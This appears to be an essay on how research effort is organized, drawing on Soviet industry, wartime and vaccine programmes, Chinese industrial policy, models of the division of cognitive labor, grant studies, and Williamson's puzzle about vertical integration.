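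Even a few revolutionary products from communist countries would make low income a much more plausible explanation for those countries' poor record. Suppose a list of such products has 50 entries, and the communist countries' income suggests they should have produced a tenth of them. If each product arose independently, the chance that they produced none is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so low income would be a poor explanation. But the chance that they produced two or fewer is 11 per cent. A list of products that succeeded in world markets would also favour the countries that traded most.

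Evidence about how Soviet factories worked is more informative than the count. The American economist Joseph Berliner's 1976 book *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* examined the system's prices, decision rules, incentives and organization. Schroeder thinks incentives may have been the greatest obstacle to innovation. Managers earned a sizeable bonus for meeting their output target, lost heavily if they fell slightly short, and gained little by exceeding it.

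Suppose a manager gets 1,000 roubles for meeting the target, nothing for missing it, and 20 roubles for each per cent above it. A new machine has an 80 per cent chance of raising output to 5 per cent above the target. Otherwise, installing it disrupts production and the factory misses the target. The machine is worth

0.8 × (1,000 + 5 × 20) = 880 roubles

to the manager on average, so he is better off without it. He would need a chance of success above 91 per cent to want it. Even then, the planners would probably raise his target the following year. Managers who did find improvements often hid them for this reason.

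Other rules rewarded the appearance of novelty. Factories could charge more for new products, so some made small changes to old ones and relabelled them. Design agencies often paid their staff by the number of designs, and got many trivial ones. Institutes had little contact with the factories that would use their work, and a ministry typically chose the factory only after the institute had finished.

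A factory that didn't innovate faced little risk. Customers took its products because planners allocated them, and banks and officials covered any losses. The factory lacked what Berliner called the "invisible foot" of competition, the threat to firms that fail to innovate. In a market, the manager in the example would also have to consider what would happen if a rival installed the machine first.

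Much of this is a failure of incentives that a planner would avoid if its factories did not need bonuses, but other faults would remain. Ministries had orders to follow a "uniform technical policy", which reduced the number of approaches tried. Planners also wanted predictable results, so they tended to suppress inventions from below that might disrupt the plan. The Soviet record doesn't show how much each fault contributed, because they all occurred together.

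Poverty and war also complicate the comparison with the West. *Communism and Economic Modernization* (Harrison, 2012) cites an analysis by Nicholas Crafts and Gianni Toniolo that allows for the tendency of poorer countries to grow faster. The analysis found that between 1950 and 1973, Eastern European incomes grew 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than those of Western European countries with the same starting income. Over 23 years, that gap leaves incomes about a quarter lower. East Germany also fell behind West Germany, Estonia behind Finland, and North Korea behind South Korea, although the countries in each pair were not identical at the start.

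These comparisons measure growth, and countries that are catching up grow mostly by adopting existing technology. They also can't separate the effects of planning from those of political repression or limited trade. For instance, Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. But buying foreign machines often did not help much, because they fitted badly into old plants and workers had to learn to use them. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson, 1981) therefore distinguishes the transfer of hardware from the transfer of expertise.

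### Soviet rockets and the race to the Moon

The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961. Harrison points out that it also achieved strategic military parity with the United States despite weak economic growth. He takes this as a sign that its rulers cared more about security than living standards.

The Soviet Union's weapons industries were its most successful. They had priority for the best engineers and materials, but their designers also faced competition. The government paid for all the work, yet several bureaus designed fighters, including Mikoyan, Sukhoi and Yakovlev, and several others designed rockets. Their weapons also had to compete with American ones, a standard that no Soviet ministry could lower.

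The Soviet Union failed to land anyone on the Moon despite having rival design teams and a clear goal. Sergei Korolev and Vladimir Chelomei led competing lunar projects in the 1960s, which divided limited money, and Korolev fell out with the leading engine designer over which fuel to use. Korolev's bureau built the N1, a rocket with 30 engines in its first stage, but never fired the complete stage on a test stand. All four N1 launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed. The American programme was also centrally directed, but it had far more money, tested its rocket stages on the ground, and landed people on the Moon in 1969.

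### The atomic bomb

In May 1942, American officials were considering five ways to make material for an atomic bomb, and they expected each to cost about $100 million. Three would separate the rare, usable form of uranium from the common one by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers, spinning it in centrifuges, or using magnets to bend the paths of charged atoms. The other two would make plutonium in a reactor, with either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons. By Scherer's count, the officials carried four of the methods through to production.

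The rankings of uranium enrichment methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, porous barriers and centrifuges looked best. The centrifuges then proved intractable, and officials cancelled the production plant in November 1942. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium enriched by a combination of barriers and magnets. If officials had backed only one of their two favourites in December 1941, they might have picked the centrifuge and had no uranium bomb by 1945. They were right to drop centrifuges under a wartime deadline, although the method later worked well enough to become the preferred one for poorer countries.

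A second success has no value in Nelson's model of the fighter, but it was valuable at the uranium plants because the magnets could further enrich material that had already passed through the barriers. The two methods started as rivals and were later used as stages in one process.

The officials hedged on the design of the bomb too. One design used a gun to fire one piece of uranium into another, and the other used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium. The designers had hoped to use a gun for plutonium as well, but in 1944 they discovered that plutonium from the production reactors would start to react too early. Work on the explosive design was already under way, so they expanded it.

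In the Manhattan Project, the president's advisers controlled the money, but the ideas came from groups with different expertise. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley championed separating uranium with magnets, Harold Urey's group at Columbia worked on separating it with porous barriers, and Arthur Compton's group in Chicago built reactors. Their proposals were less likely to share the same errors than if one group had made them all.

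Germany's wartime work on nuclear fission shows the risk of pursuing fewer approaches. In 1941, a measurement on impure graphite made the material look unsuitable for reactors. The Germans largely gave up on it and came to depend on scarce heavy water, most of it from a single plant in Norway. They never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Germany also spent far less than the United States, so largely abandoning graphite was probably only part of the reason.

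People remember the Manhattan Project partly because it succeeded, which makes it a poor guide to how often such projects work. It also had unusual advantages. Physicists already knew that fission released energy, the government would pay almost anything to get the bomb first, and a test explosion would clearly show whether it worked. Secrecy kept out private competitors, so nobody can say how a more open search would have done.

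### Fighters that did not follow the plan

Designers of fighter aircraft had a less settled goal. Most of the six fighters Klein studied ended up with different engines or roles from those planned. Of the 24 weapon projects he also examined, all begun after the Second World War, only three kept the engine their planners had first chosen. Nine had three or more engines at different times, and several had as many as five.

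Even the fighter that kept both its technology and its role became less important than its planners intended. Another fighter, begun for a different purpose, was already doing the job about as well.

The work was unpredictable even when engineers knew the science. Most American airborne radars of the period used principles known since the end of the war. Yet in ten of the twelve radar programmes that Klein examined, the work remaining after the first full-scale test cost several times as much as everything before it. Much of the money went on making the equipment reliable. Engineers ran it until it broke, changed whatever had failed, and then tested it under harder conditions. Klein also describes how an error in one part could force changes to others. If a guidance system expected to weigh 300 pounds weighed four times as much, designers might have to change the rest of the missile.

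The armed forces coped by changing their plans. They could swap engines because several manufacturers were developing them. In Britain, some companies built both aircraft and engines and usually planned to use their own engines in their aircraft, but Klein found that they seldom managed to. Having one company do both jobs evidently did not make the results much easier to predict.

Klein drew on about 50 case studies, and he and his colleagues were well into the work before they began to see which hypotheses they could test statistically. Most of the cases were military projects, and many were meant to produce large advances, so they probably make ordinary development look less predictable than it is. They are good evidence against fixing a detailed design at the start of an ambitious project, but weaker evidence on whether a government should run one, because Klein had no comparable group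 of fighter aircraft ordered by private buyers.

### The American wartime research office

The American atomic bomb project began as one of dozens of programmes at the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which the engineer Vannevar Bush led during the Second World War. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, trace the office to an eight-member committee that President Franklin Roosevelt created in June 1940. Annual spending rose from $6.2 million in the first year to $167.5 million four years later, and totalled $536 million across more than 2,500 contracts. The office's researchers also worked on radar, rockets, penicillin, malaria and a fuse that set off a shell near its target.

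The office chose its research problems centrally. Its scientific divisions started from military needs and mostly relied on existing basic science. But Bush and his colleagues decided at their first meeting to pay outside researchers instead of building their own laboratories, which was unusual for a government at the time. The contracts paid for research on a problem and did not require a particular result. They often ran for only six months, on the understanding that the office would extend them if the work went well. Researchers usually started before anyone had signed the contract.

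The office could let contractors explore and still stop paying for work that disappointed. Malaria research received the most medical funding, $5.5 million of about $24.7 million. Researchers screened some 14,000 compounds, and the search led to chloroquine, which became a standard treatment. The German company Bayer had made the same compound in 1934 but set it aside as too toxic, so a second group, running its own tests, found a use for a drug that the first had rejected. For penicillin, the office paid chemists to try to synthesize the drug while others worked on growing the mould in large tanks. The chemists did not find a practical method during the war, and the troops' penicillin came from mould grown in the tanks.

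In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) argue that people who call for a new Manhattan Project often have the wrong model in mind, and that the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development as a whole is sometimes a better one. They warn that some of the evidence comes from participants who wanted to influence later science policy. The office also favoured institutions that were already strong, and ten states received about 90 per cent of its spending. Concentrating the money was probably a sensible way to get quick results, but it left out many researchers.

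The office's funding had effects long after the war. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, use data on all the inventions the office funded and find that the funding helped create clusters of technology firms across the country. High-tech employment and the founding of new firms also rose in those places, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s, probably because researchers and firms benefit from being near each other, so places with an early lead can keep it.

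This is good evidence that a large burst of research spending can have lasting effects, but it doesn't show that choosing the projects centrally caused them. Testing that would require comparing the office with another way of distributing the same $536 million, such as letting scientists propose their own topics.

Secrecy kept weapons technology from the enemy but also stopped other inventors from building on it. According to *Crisis Innovation*, a review of research on the subject, the government kept more than half of new patents secret at the height of the war in fields such as radar and atomic energy, and up to 90 per cent in some of them. The government may have hidden or discouraged some of the private innovation that seems to be missing from the war years.

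### The COVID-19 vaccine programme

In May 2020, the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to have 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021. It backed six vaccines, two based on each of three technologies. Moderna and Pfizer, with its German partner BioNTech, used messenger RNA, which instructs a person's cells to make a viral protein. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson delivered similar instructions in a harmless virus. Novavax and a partnership of Sanofi and GSK made the protein directly.

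| Technology | Vaccine | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA | Pfizer and BioNTech | Authorized in December 2020 |
| Messenger RNA | Moderna | Authorized in December 2020 |
| Viral vector | Johnson & Johnson | Authorized in February 2021, later restricted because of rare blood clots |
| Viral vector | AstraZeneca | Never authorized, though widely used elsewhere |
| Protein | Novavax | Authorized in July 2022 |
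| Protein | Sanofi and GSK | Never authorized; the first version worked poorly in older people |

Protein vaccines were the most established of the three technologies, as doctors had used them against hepatitis B for decades. Regulators had not yet approved a messenger RNA vaccine for any disease. A planner who backed only the proven technology might have waited until July 2022 for a vaccine, 19 months longer than the actual programme took. The delay might have been shorter if Novavax had received all the money and attention, but it would still have had manufacturing problems.

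Success was relatively easy to measure, so officials did not have to judge whether a vaccine was elegantly designed or its maker well run. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, 162 of the first 170 COVID-19 cases were in the placebo group and 8 were in the vaccine group. The two groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented roughly 95 per cent of cases among those who received it.

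The government directed only part of this work. Pfizer accepted an advance order of $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses but took no development money from the programme, and BioNTech had support from the German government. All the companies drew on years of earlier research into coronaviruses and messenger RNA, much of it publicly funded. The programme contributed mainly by guaranteeing sales, paying for trials, and having factories ready before the results came in, much as Ahuja and colleagues recommended. It is hard to know how much later the vaccines would have arrived without the programme.

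Gross and Sampat agree that the American response succeeded in its aims, but criticize it as too narrow. The pandemic raised dozens of research problems, including treatment and testing, and they argue that an organization like the wartime office might have dealt with more of them. They also accept that research capacity is much more widely spread now than in 1940, which may explain why the response was decentralized.

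### Chinese electric cars and airliners

China is the main challenge to the view that communist states can't keep up technologically. In 2012, Harrison wrote that it was the only country where communist rulers had kept changing their institutions as the economy caught up. He credited a new bargain that gave political and economic interests a stake in reform.

Electric cars fit this description. The national government decided that China should lead the industry and subsidized buyers for more than a decade, while cities and provinces backed local manufacturers. Hundreds of firms entered, and many have since failed. In 2025, BYD, a private company that began as a battery maker, outsold Tesla in fully electric cars over a full year for the first time.

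China's government was better at choosing to promote electric cars than at choosing their batteries. From 2017, it paid larger subsidies for cars whose batteries stored more energy per kilogram. This favoured batteries containing nickel over those made with iron phosphate, which are heavier but cheaper and less likely to catch fire. As the subsidies shrank, carmakers returned to iron phosphate batteries, which now power most electric cars made in China. They could do so because some firms had kept working on these batteries.

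The government relied on a single state-owned company, Comac, to build large airliners. Its C919, which uses engines from a French-American supplier, first carried passengers in 2023. Comac planned to deliver 75 in 2025 but delivered fewer than 25. The lack of domestic competitors is only one possible explanation for the shortfall, because airliners are harder to build and certify than cars, and the United States briefly suspended engine exports that year.

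BYD's sales also don't show that the policy was worth its cost. China has the world's largest car market, and foreign carmakers had trained many of its suppliers. Both may have helped BYD. A full account would include the subsidies to firms that failed and what the same money could have achieved elsewhere.

### Does a clear goal explain the difference?

One explanation for this mixed record is that central direction works when the goal is clear and success is easy to check, and works badly when people still have to discover what they want. The bomb and the vaccines fit the first case. Soviet consumer goods fit the second, as Hayek would have expected, since he thought people learn which goods are worth making through competition. Klein's fighters fall in between, because engineers could measure an aircraft's speed but nobody knew which role it would need to fill by the time it was ready.

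The Soviet Moon programme shows that a clear goal is not enough. Soviet factories are a more serious problem for the idea that clear goals explain success, because their output targets were also clear and easy to check. Managers often met these targets while customers still got poor products. A clear target only helps if meeting it gives people what they want. A vaccine trial tests whether the vaccine prevents disease, which is very close to the programme's purpose. The value of a factory's output is a poor guide to whether anyone would choose to buy it.

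Clear goals also tend to attract money. The bomb, the vaccines and the American Moon landing all had large budgets and urgent deadlines, and the first two projects funded several methods at once. The money, the urgency or the use of several methods may have mattered as much as the clarity of the goal. Historians can't separate these factors by studying a handful of famous projects, especially when they know in hindsight which goals were achievable.

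Governments can also pay for research whose most valuable use nobody has foreseen, if they leave researchers enough freedom. In the late 1960s, the United States Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, funded a computer network, the ARPANET, mainly so that researchers could share distant machines. In 1971, without being asked, the engineer Ray Tomlinson wrote a program for sending messages between ARPANET computers. Within about two years, email made up most of the network's traffic.

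## How should scientific effort be spread across approaches?

Scientists who are free to choose their own work, as Tomlinson was, can still choose badly as a group. If they all take the approach that looks most likely to succeed, nobody tries the others.

Suppose a problem has two possible approaches. Approach A is viable with probability 0.6 and approach B with probability 0.3, independently of each other. Each researcher on a viable approach has a 20 per cent chance of solving the problem. With n researchers on A and m on B, the chance that at least one of them solves it is

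1 − [1 − 0.6(1 − 0.8ⁿ)] × [1 − 0.3(1 − 0.8ᵐ)].

If ten researchers all work on A, the chance of solving the problem is 54 per cent. The best split, eight on A and two on B, raises it only to 55 per cent, and an even split lowers it to 52. With a hundred researchers, putting everyone on A gives 60 per cent, moving ten of them to B gives 71, and an even split gives 72. With so many people on A, somebody will almost certainly solve the problem if A is viable, and extra people won't help if it isn't. Spreading researchers across approaches therefore matters more when there are more of them.

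The gain also depends on how the approaches are related.

| Relation between A and B | Best chance with 10 researchers | Best chance with 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| At most one is viable | 62% (seven on A, three on B) | 90% |
| Independent | 55% (eight on A, two on B) | 72% |
| B is viable only if A is | 54% (all on A) | 60% |

In the last row, B fails whenever A does, so working on it adds nothing however many researchers there are.

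### Individual and community choices

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who all want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agree that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use them. But only the models could have worked, so the chemists have not found the structure. Each made a reasonable choice, but a ruler who wanted the answer would have assigned some chemists to each method.

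Kitcher found a similar pattern in the history of science. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents, yet a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift. Geologists accepted that continents move in the 1960s. Kitcher also thought it was not a bad thing that Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston long after most chemists had given it up, so his argument doesn't depend on the minority turning out to be right.

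He worked out the best division for two methods that cannot both succeed. If n people give method i a chance of pᵢ(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), a community of N people should put

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

of them on the better method. A large k means that a few people are enough to get most of what a method can offer. In the two-approach example k is about 0.22, so A should have about three more researchers than B, whether the community has ten members or a hundred. The better approach deserves a fixed lead in numbers, and as the community grows this becomes a smaller and smaller share of the whole.

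### How credit can divide the work

A researcher who wants only the best chance of solving the problem will always choose A, which gives her a 12 per cent chance, compared with 6 per cent for B. A researcher who wants a prize also has to consider the competition. In Kitcher's model, everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win the prize, so crowding makes a method less attractive. If researchers switch methods whenever switching improves their chances, under suitable conditions the ratio of researchers on A to researchers on B settles close to p₁ to p₂, or two to one. Kitcher concluded that a desire for fame can serve the community better than a pure concern for truth.

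The philosopher Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) quotes his definition of the priority rule, under which scientists are rewarded for what they achieve, not for effort or talent, and only the first discovery of something counts as an achievement. A second discovery of the same fact usually brings society little, and Strevens argued that rewarding only the first gives scientists a reason to spread themselves efficiently across approaches.

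In the two-approach example, the race for credit spreads researchers out, but less than would be best for the community. Suppose there is one prize, and everyone who solves the problem is equally likely to have solved it first. With a hundred researchers, nobody gains by switching once 78 are on A and 22 on B. The chance of a solution is then 71.9 per cent, practically the best possible. With ten researchers, all of them stay on A, because a lone researcher on B would win less often. This remains true until the community has 18 members.

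### Why rivals may choose similar projects

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin found a general reason for this in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987). In their model, two rivals choose from a range of projects. The more similar their projects, the more likely the two are to succeed or fail together. Unusual projects cost more or are less likely to work. Society benefits only from the better result, and the winner takes the whole reward.

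Suppose one laboratory is already following an approach with a 50 per cent chance of success. A second laboratory can copy that approach or try an unrelated one with a 30 per cent chance. If it copies, both succeed or both fail. If both laboratories succeed, whichever approach the second chose, each is equally likely to be first.

| Second laboratory's choice | First laboratory wins | Second laboratory wins | Somebody succeeds |
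|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Try something unrelated | 42.5% | 22.5% | 65% |

The second laboratory does slightly better by copying the first, although this lowers society's chance of success by 15 percentage points. Choosing a different approach would mostly help its rival, which would then often succeed alone. Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". They called this tentative, and it is based on a model, not on data about what academics study.

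As in the patent race, rivals in this model spend too much on research, and in many cases they take too much risk. Their projects can therefore be very risky and still be nearly the same.

Scientists who lose a real race keep more of the credit than they do in these models. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports a study by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein of more than 1,600 races to determine the structures of biological molecules between 1999 and 2017. Teams that came second were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, but they were almost 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and their papers received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years. If losers keep most of the credit, researchers lose less by working on a crowded problem, which weakens their incentive to try something else. Fear of being beaten may partly restore that incentive, because the scientists tended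 to exaggerate the danger.

Credit doesn't always go to whoever was first. James Sakoda published a computer model of racial segregation one issue before Thomas Schelling's similar model appeared in the same journal, but the model became known as Schelling's. Rubin and Schneider simulated 100 scientists who hear about discoveries through their contacts, so news of a well-connected scientist's work travels faster. The simulated community started with the best division between two research programmes, 70 to 30, but soon drifted away from it because newcomers joined the programme where people like them had been getting credit.

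In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself examined how the priority rule can leave too many researchers in one programme. In *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017), Romero adds that the rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments. Kitcher's model assumes that everyone can recognize a correct answer. If that requires repeating experiments, the community needs work that the priority rule does little to reward.

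### Mavericks and followers

The scientists in Kitcher's model know each method's chances, whereas real scientists often learn them by trying the methods. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) therefore simulated scientists exploring a grid of 10,201 research approaches. Two hills on the grid represented groups of important approaches, and the flat ground elsewhere represented worthless ones. "Controls" climbed uphill and ignored everyone else. "Followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks" avoided them.

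Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs. Ten followers never found both, and found one in 3 per cent of runs. Mavericks did far better than either group. Weisberg and Muldoon reported that a few mavericks helped followers get unstuck, and concluded that a mixture of the two would be ideal in many fields.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the program and found that two of the three strategies did not work as described. On flat ground, the controls stood still 98 per cent of the time. Ten agents who wandered at random until they reached a hill, then climbed it, took a median of 141 steps to find both peaks, compared with 2,553 for the controls. The followers' program mistakenly used "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than", so a follower on flat ground stepped onto a new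 square, returned to the old one because it was equally good, and went back and forth forever.

Once Alexander and colleagues had corrected the error, 100 followers explored 23 per cent of the important approaches in 1,000 steps. When 50 mavericks joined them, the followers explored 21 per cent and the mavericks 19 per cent. The mixed group did better only because it had 50 more good explorers. In larger groups, scientists who moved in loose swarms, watching where their neighbours were heading, could do better than mavericks, who avoided what others had done.

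These corrections undermine the claim that mavericks inspire followers, but not Kitcher's argument. Alexander and colleagues distinguish working on different projects from choosing projects in different ways. Kitcher's prize-seekers all choose projects in the same way and still divide the work. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes some of the original results to implausible modelling choices and presents another landscape model in which a mixture of explorers and followers helps, with one restriction. Whether a mixture helps seems to depend a great deal on the landscape and on how much of it scientists can see, and nobody knows a real field's landscape in advance.

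### When scientists hear too much from one another

Communication can also make scientists give up on a good approach too soon. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than a thousand patients. Most researchers then lost interest in the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the early 1980s, and it proved right for most ulcers.

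The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this case to illustrate a model he published in 2007 and extended in 2010. In the model, scientists choose between an established treatment and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know this. Each scientist tests whichever treatment seems better to her and shares the results with her contacts. If everyone sees misleadingly poor early results for the new treatment, everyone may drop it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that communities in which each scientist had only a few contacts settled on the better treatment more often than communities in which everyone saw all the results, but took longer.

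Suppose the old treatment works for 50 per cent of patients and the new one for 60 per cent. Three groups each try the new one on ten patients and give it up if fewer than half recover. Each group has a 17 per cent chance of giving up the better treatment. If the groups work separately, the chance that all three give it up is only 0.5 per cent. If they pool their 30 patients and decide together by the same rule, that chance rises to about 10 per cent. Pooling makes each group's decision better informed, but all three are more likely to abandon the better treatment because their decisions are no longer independent.

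With 300 patients, however, the pooled result would mislead them well under 0.1 per cent of the time, so there would be little reason to keep the groups apart. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, a 2017 paper by Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, showed that Zollman's result is similarly limited. They varied the number of scientists, the amount of data in each round and the difference between the treatments. Sparse communication helped noticeably only when learning was hard, with few scientists, little data and nearly equal treatments. Otherwise, well-connected communities were about as accurate and reached the answer sooner.

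Wu and O'Connor (2021), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the mechanisms that keep a community trying different approaches can also stop it from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. The delay does harm if patients get the worse treatment in the meantime. Preventing scientists from talking is therefore a poor general policy. A funder could instead let them share everything and pay a few to continue with the unpopular option.

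### The case for concentration

Dividing researchers can leave every group too small. Kitcher also considered methods that progress slowly until enough people have joined. Suppose only one of two methods, A and B, can work, and each needs 50 people to reach its full chance of success, which is 60 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B. Under his formula, one person working on B achieves 0.1 per cent of its full chance, ten people achieve 10 per cent and 25 people achieve half. A community of 100 should split evenly, which gives a 90 per cent chance of success. But if everyone starts on A, no one seeking a prize will switch to B alone. About 26 people would have to move together for the switch to be worthwhile for them, so Kitcher saw some advantage in laboratory directors who can take their staff with them.

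If each method needed all 100 people to reach its full promise, the whole community should work on A. Dasgupta and Maskin make the same exception to their case for variety, because large gains from scale can outweigh the benefit of a second project.

Duplicated equipment has a similar effect. In the original example with ten researchers, moving two to B adds 1.8 percentage points to the chance of a solution. If a solution is worth $100 million, the move is worth $1.8 million, so B is worth starting only if its equipment costs no more than that. With a hundred researchers, dividing them evenly is worth $12 million.

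Particle physicists share a single Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, because a second would be very expensive. But they built two general-purpose detectors on it, ATLAS and CMS, with different designs and separate teams. In July 2012, both teams announced that they had found a new particle, which turned out to be the Higgs boson. The physicists concentrated their spending on the accelerator and kept the measurements largely independent, though an accelerator failure would have hurt both teams.

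### Evidence from grants

O'Connor argues in *Modelling Scientific Communities* (2023) that most models of science are best used together with empirical methods. Grants are a good subject for empirical study, since their terms affect how much risk a scientist can take.

*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports people instead of specific projects. It appointed scientists for five years, usually renewed the appointment at least once, and let them change direction. Standard grants from the National Institutes of Health were shorter and paid for a project that the scientist had described in advance. The study followed 73 Howard Hughes investigators and 393 similar scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, and weighted the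 second group so that the two groups' earlier records were comparable.

Howard Hughes investigators published 39 per cent more papers than expected and 96 per cent more papers in the most cited 1 per cent. They also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Both increases are what one would expect from people taking bigger risks, and the subjects of their papers also changed more. But the institute had picked these scientists for their promise, which past publications may not fully capture, and it also gave them generous funding. The study is fairly good evidence for the effect of the program as a whole, but it can't show how much of that effect came from the longer funding term or the freedom.

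Giving scientists long, generous grants means funding fewer of them. Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie examined this trade-off in *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013) by studying Canadian researchers in three disciplines. They compared each researcher's grant money with the number of papers they published over four years, the citations those papers received, the citations to the most cited one, and the number that were highly cited. Researchers with more money did only slightly better, and impact per dollar was generally lower for those with large grants. Researchers with additional money from a second federal agency were no more productive than those without it.

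This evidence favours many small grants, at least for individual university researchers. It is weaker for expensive fields, where dividing the money could leave nobody able to do the work. The comparison was also not an experiment, and citations may not reflect the value of an approach that fails but rules something out.

In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared applicants to the National Institutes of Health who fell just above and just below the line for funding. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. This suggests that a funder could move some money from borderline applications to neglected approaches without losing many papers. It doesn't show that research funding as a whole has so little effect, because many of the unsuccessful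 applicants probably found money elsewhere.

### AI and the breadth of science

Researchers who use AI may be crowding into fewer topics. For *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans studied 41.3 million natural science papers. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, then compared how widely samples of papers with and without AI were spread across subjects.

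Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics. Engagement between the later papers that built on them was also 22 per cent lower, which suggests that many researchers were working on the same popular results without building on one another's work.

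This resembles Kitcher's conflict between what is good for each scientist and what is good for all of them, though the narrowing of subjects is small and AI may not have caused it. AI tools work best where data are plentiful, so scientists already studying such subjects may have been the first to adopt them. Most of the papers predate AI agents that can carry out research projects. The study also measured which subjects scientists chose, not whether AI models tend to produce similar ideas.

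Even a modest narrowing of the range of approaches could do more harm as AI makes researchers more productive. If AI let each of the ten researchers in the two-approach example do the work of three, the chance of a solution would be 60 per cent with everyone on A and 70 per cent with the best split. The gap between the two would grow from about 2 percentage points to about 10.

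## Can one large organization do everything a market does?

A funder who wanted researchers spread across approaches could buy every laboratory in the field, tell each to carry on as before, and step in only to move people from a crowded approach to a neglected one. The economist Oliver Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, asked a general version of this question. If one company bought up many small ones, what would stop it from matching all that they achieved separately, and then improving on it? The puzzle runs as follows:

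1. Put two independent firms under one owner.
2. Tell both to behave exactly as before. Together they do as well as they did apart.
3. Let the owner intervene only where this brings a net gain. Now they sometimes do better.
4. Add a third firm, then a fourth, until one firm owns everything.

Step 3 is selective intervention. The economy is not one firm, and Williamson doubted that competition law alone explains why, so some part of the argument must be wrong.

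Earlier attempts to find the fault failed. In the 1960s, Williamson himself blamed the distortion of messages as they pass through layers of management. He cited an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and ended up with a cat. But an owner who intervenes selectively can leave most decisions with the people who made them before the merger, so most messages don't have to reach the top.

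### The acquired supplier

Williamson's main case is a manufacturer that buys one of its suppliers. This makes most sense when the two firms depend on each other. Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, repeats the example of an oil well in a desert, joined by pipeline to a single refinery. If circumstances change, the owners of the well and the refinery have to bargain, because neither has another trading partner. A well on the coast can ship its oil to many refineries, so there is less reason to combine it with one of them.

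Suppose a carmaker buys the workshop that makes its door locks, and the former owner stays on as manager. The workshop sells the carmaker a million locks a year at $100 each. This is a transfer price, the price one part of a firm charges another. Each lock costs $90 to make, and the carmaker lets the manager keep the whole $10 million profit to preserve his incentives. In return, he must follow the carmaker's orders when conditions change. This arrangement leads to three problems.

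The manager no longer owns the machines. Maintaining them costs $3 million a year, and if he skips it for two years he keeps $6 million. The damage may come to $15 million, but the carmaker pays for it. The carmaker can send inspectors, but nobody had that expense when the manager owned the workshop.

The carmaker controls the accounts. It can halve the manager's income by cutting the transfer price to $95, and it can charge the workshop for a larger share of head-office costs. When the manager was independent, he could have refused and put his machines to another use, but they are no longer his.

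The manager therefore has less reason to innovate. Suppose a new process would cost him $4 million and save $2 a lock for five years, or $10 million in all. If he expects the carmaker to cut the transfer price by $2 after the first year, he will get back only $2 million, so he won't adopt the process. Soviet managers hid improvements for much the same reason. Williamson points out that the manager's suspicion is enough to cause this, even if the carmaker wouldn't cheat, when honesty is very costly to prove.

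The carmaker will probably give up and pay him a salary, with regular inspections. He then has little reason to wear out the machines or worry about the accounts, but he also gains less from finding a cheaper process. Williamson concluded that the merged firm does better in some ways and worse in others. Merging is worthwhile when the two businesses depend on each other so heavily that easier adjustment outweighs the weaker incentives.

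In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) reduced the arrangement to four promises. The buyer promises to let the supplier keep its profits, to intervene only when there is a net gain, and to report and share that gain honestly. The supplier promises to take care of the machines. None of these promises is self-enforcing, and although courts hear disputes between firms, they mostly leave a firm to settle its internal disputes itself.

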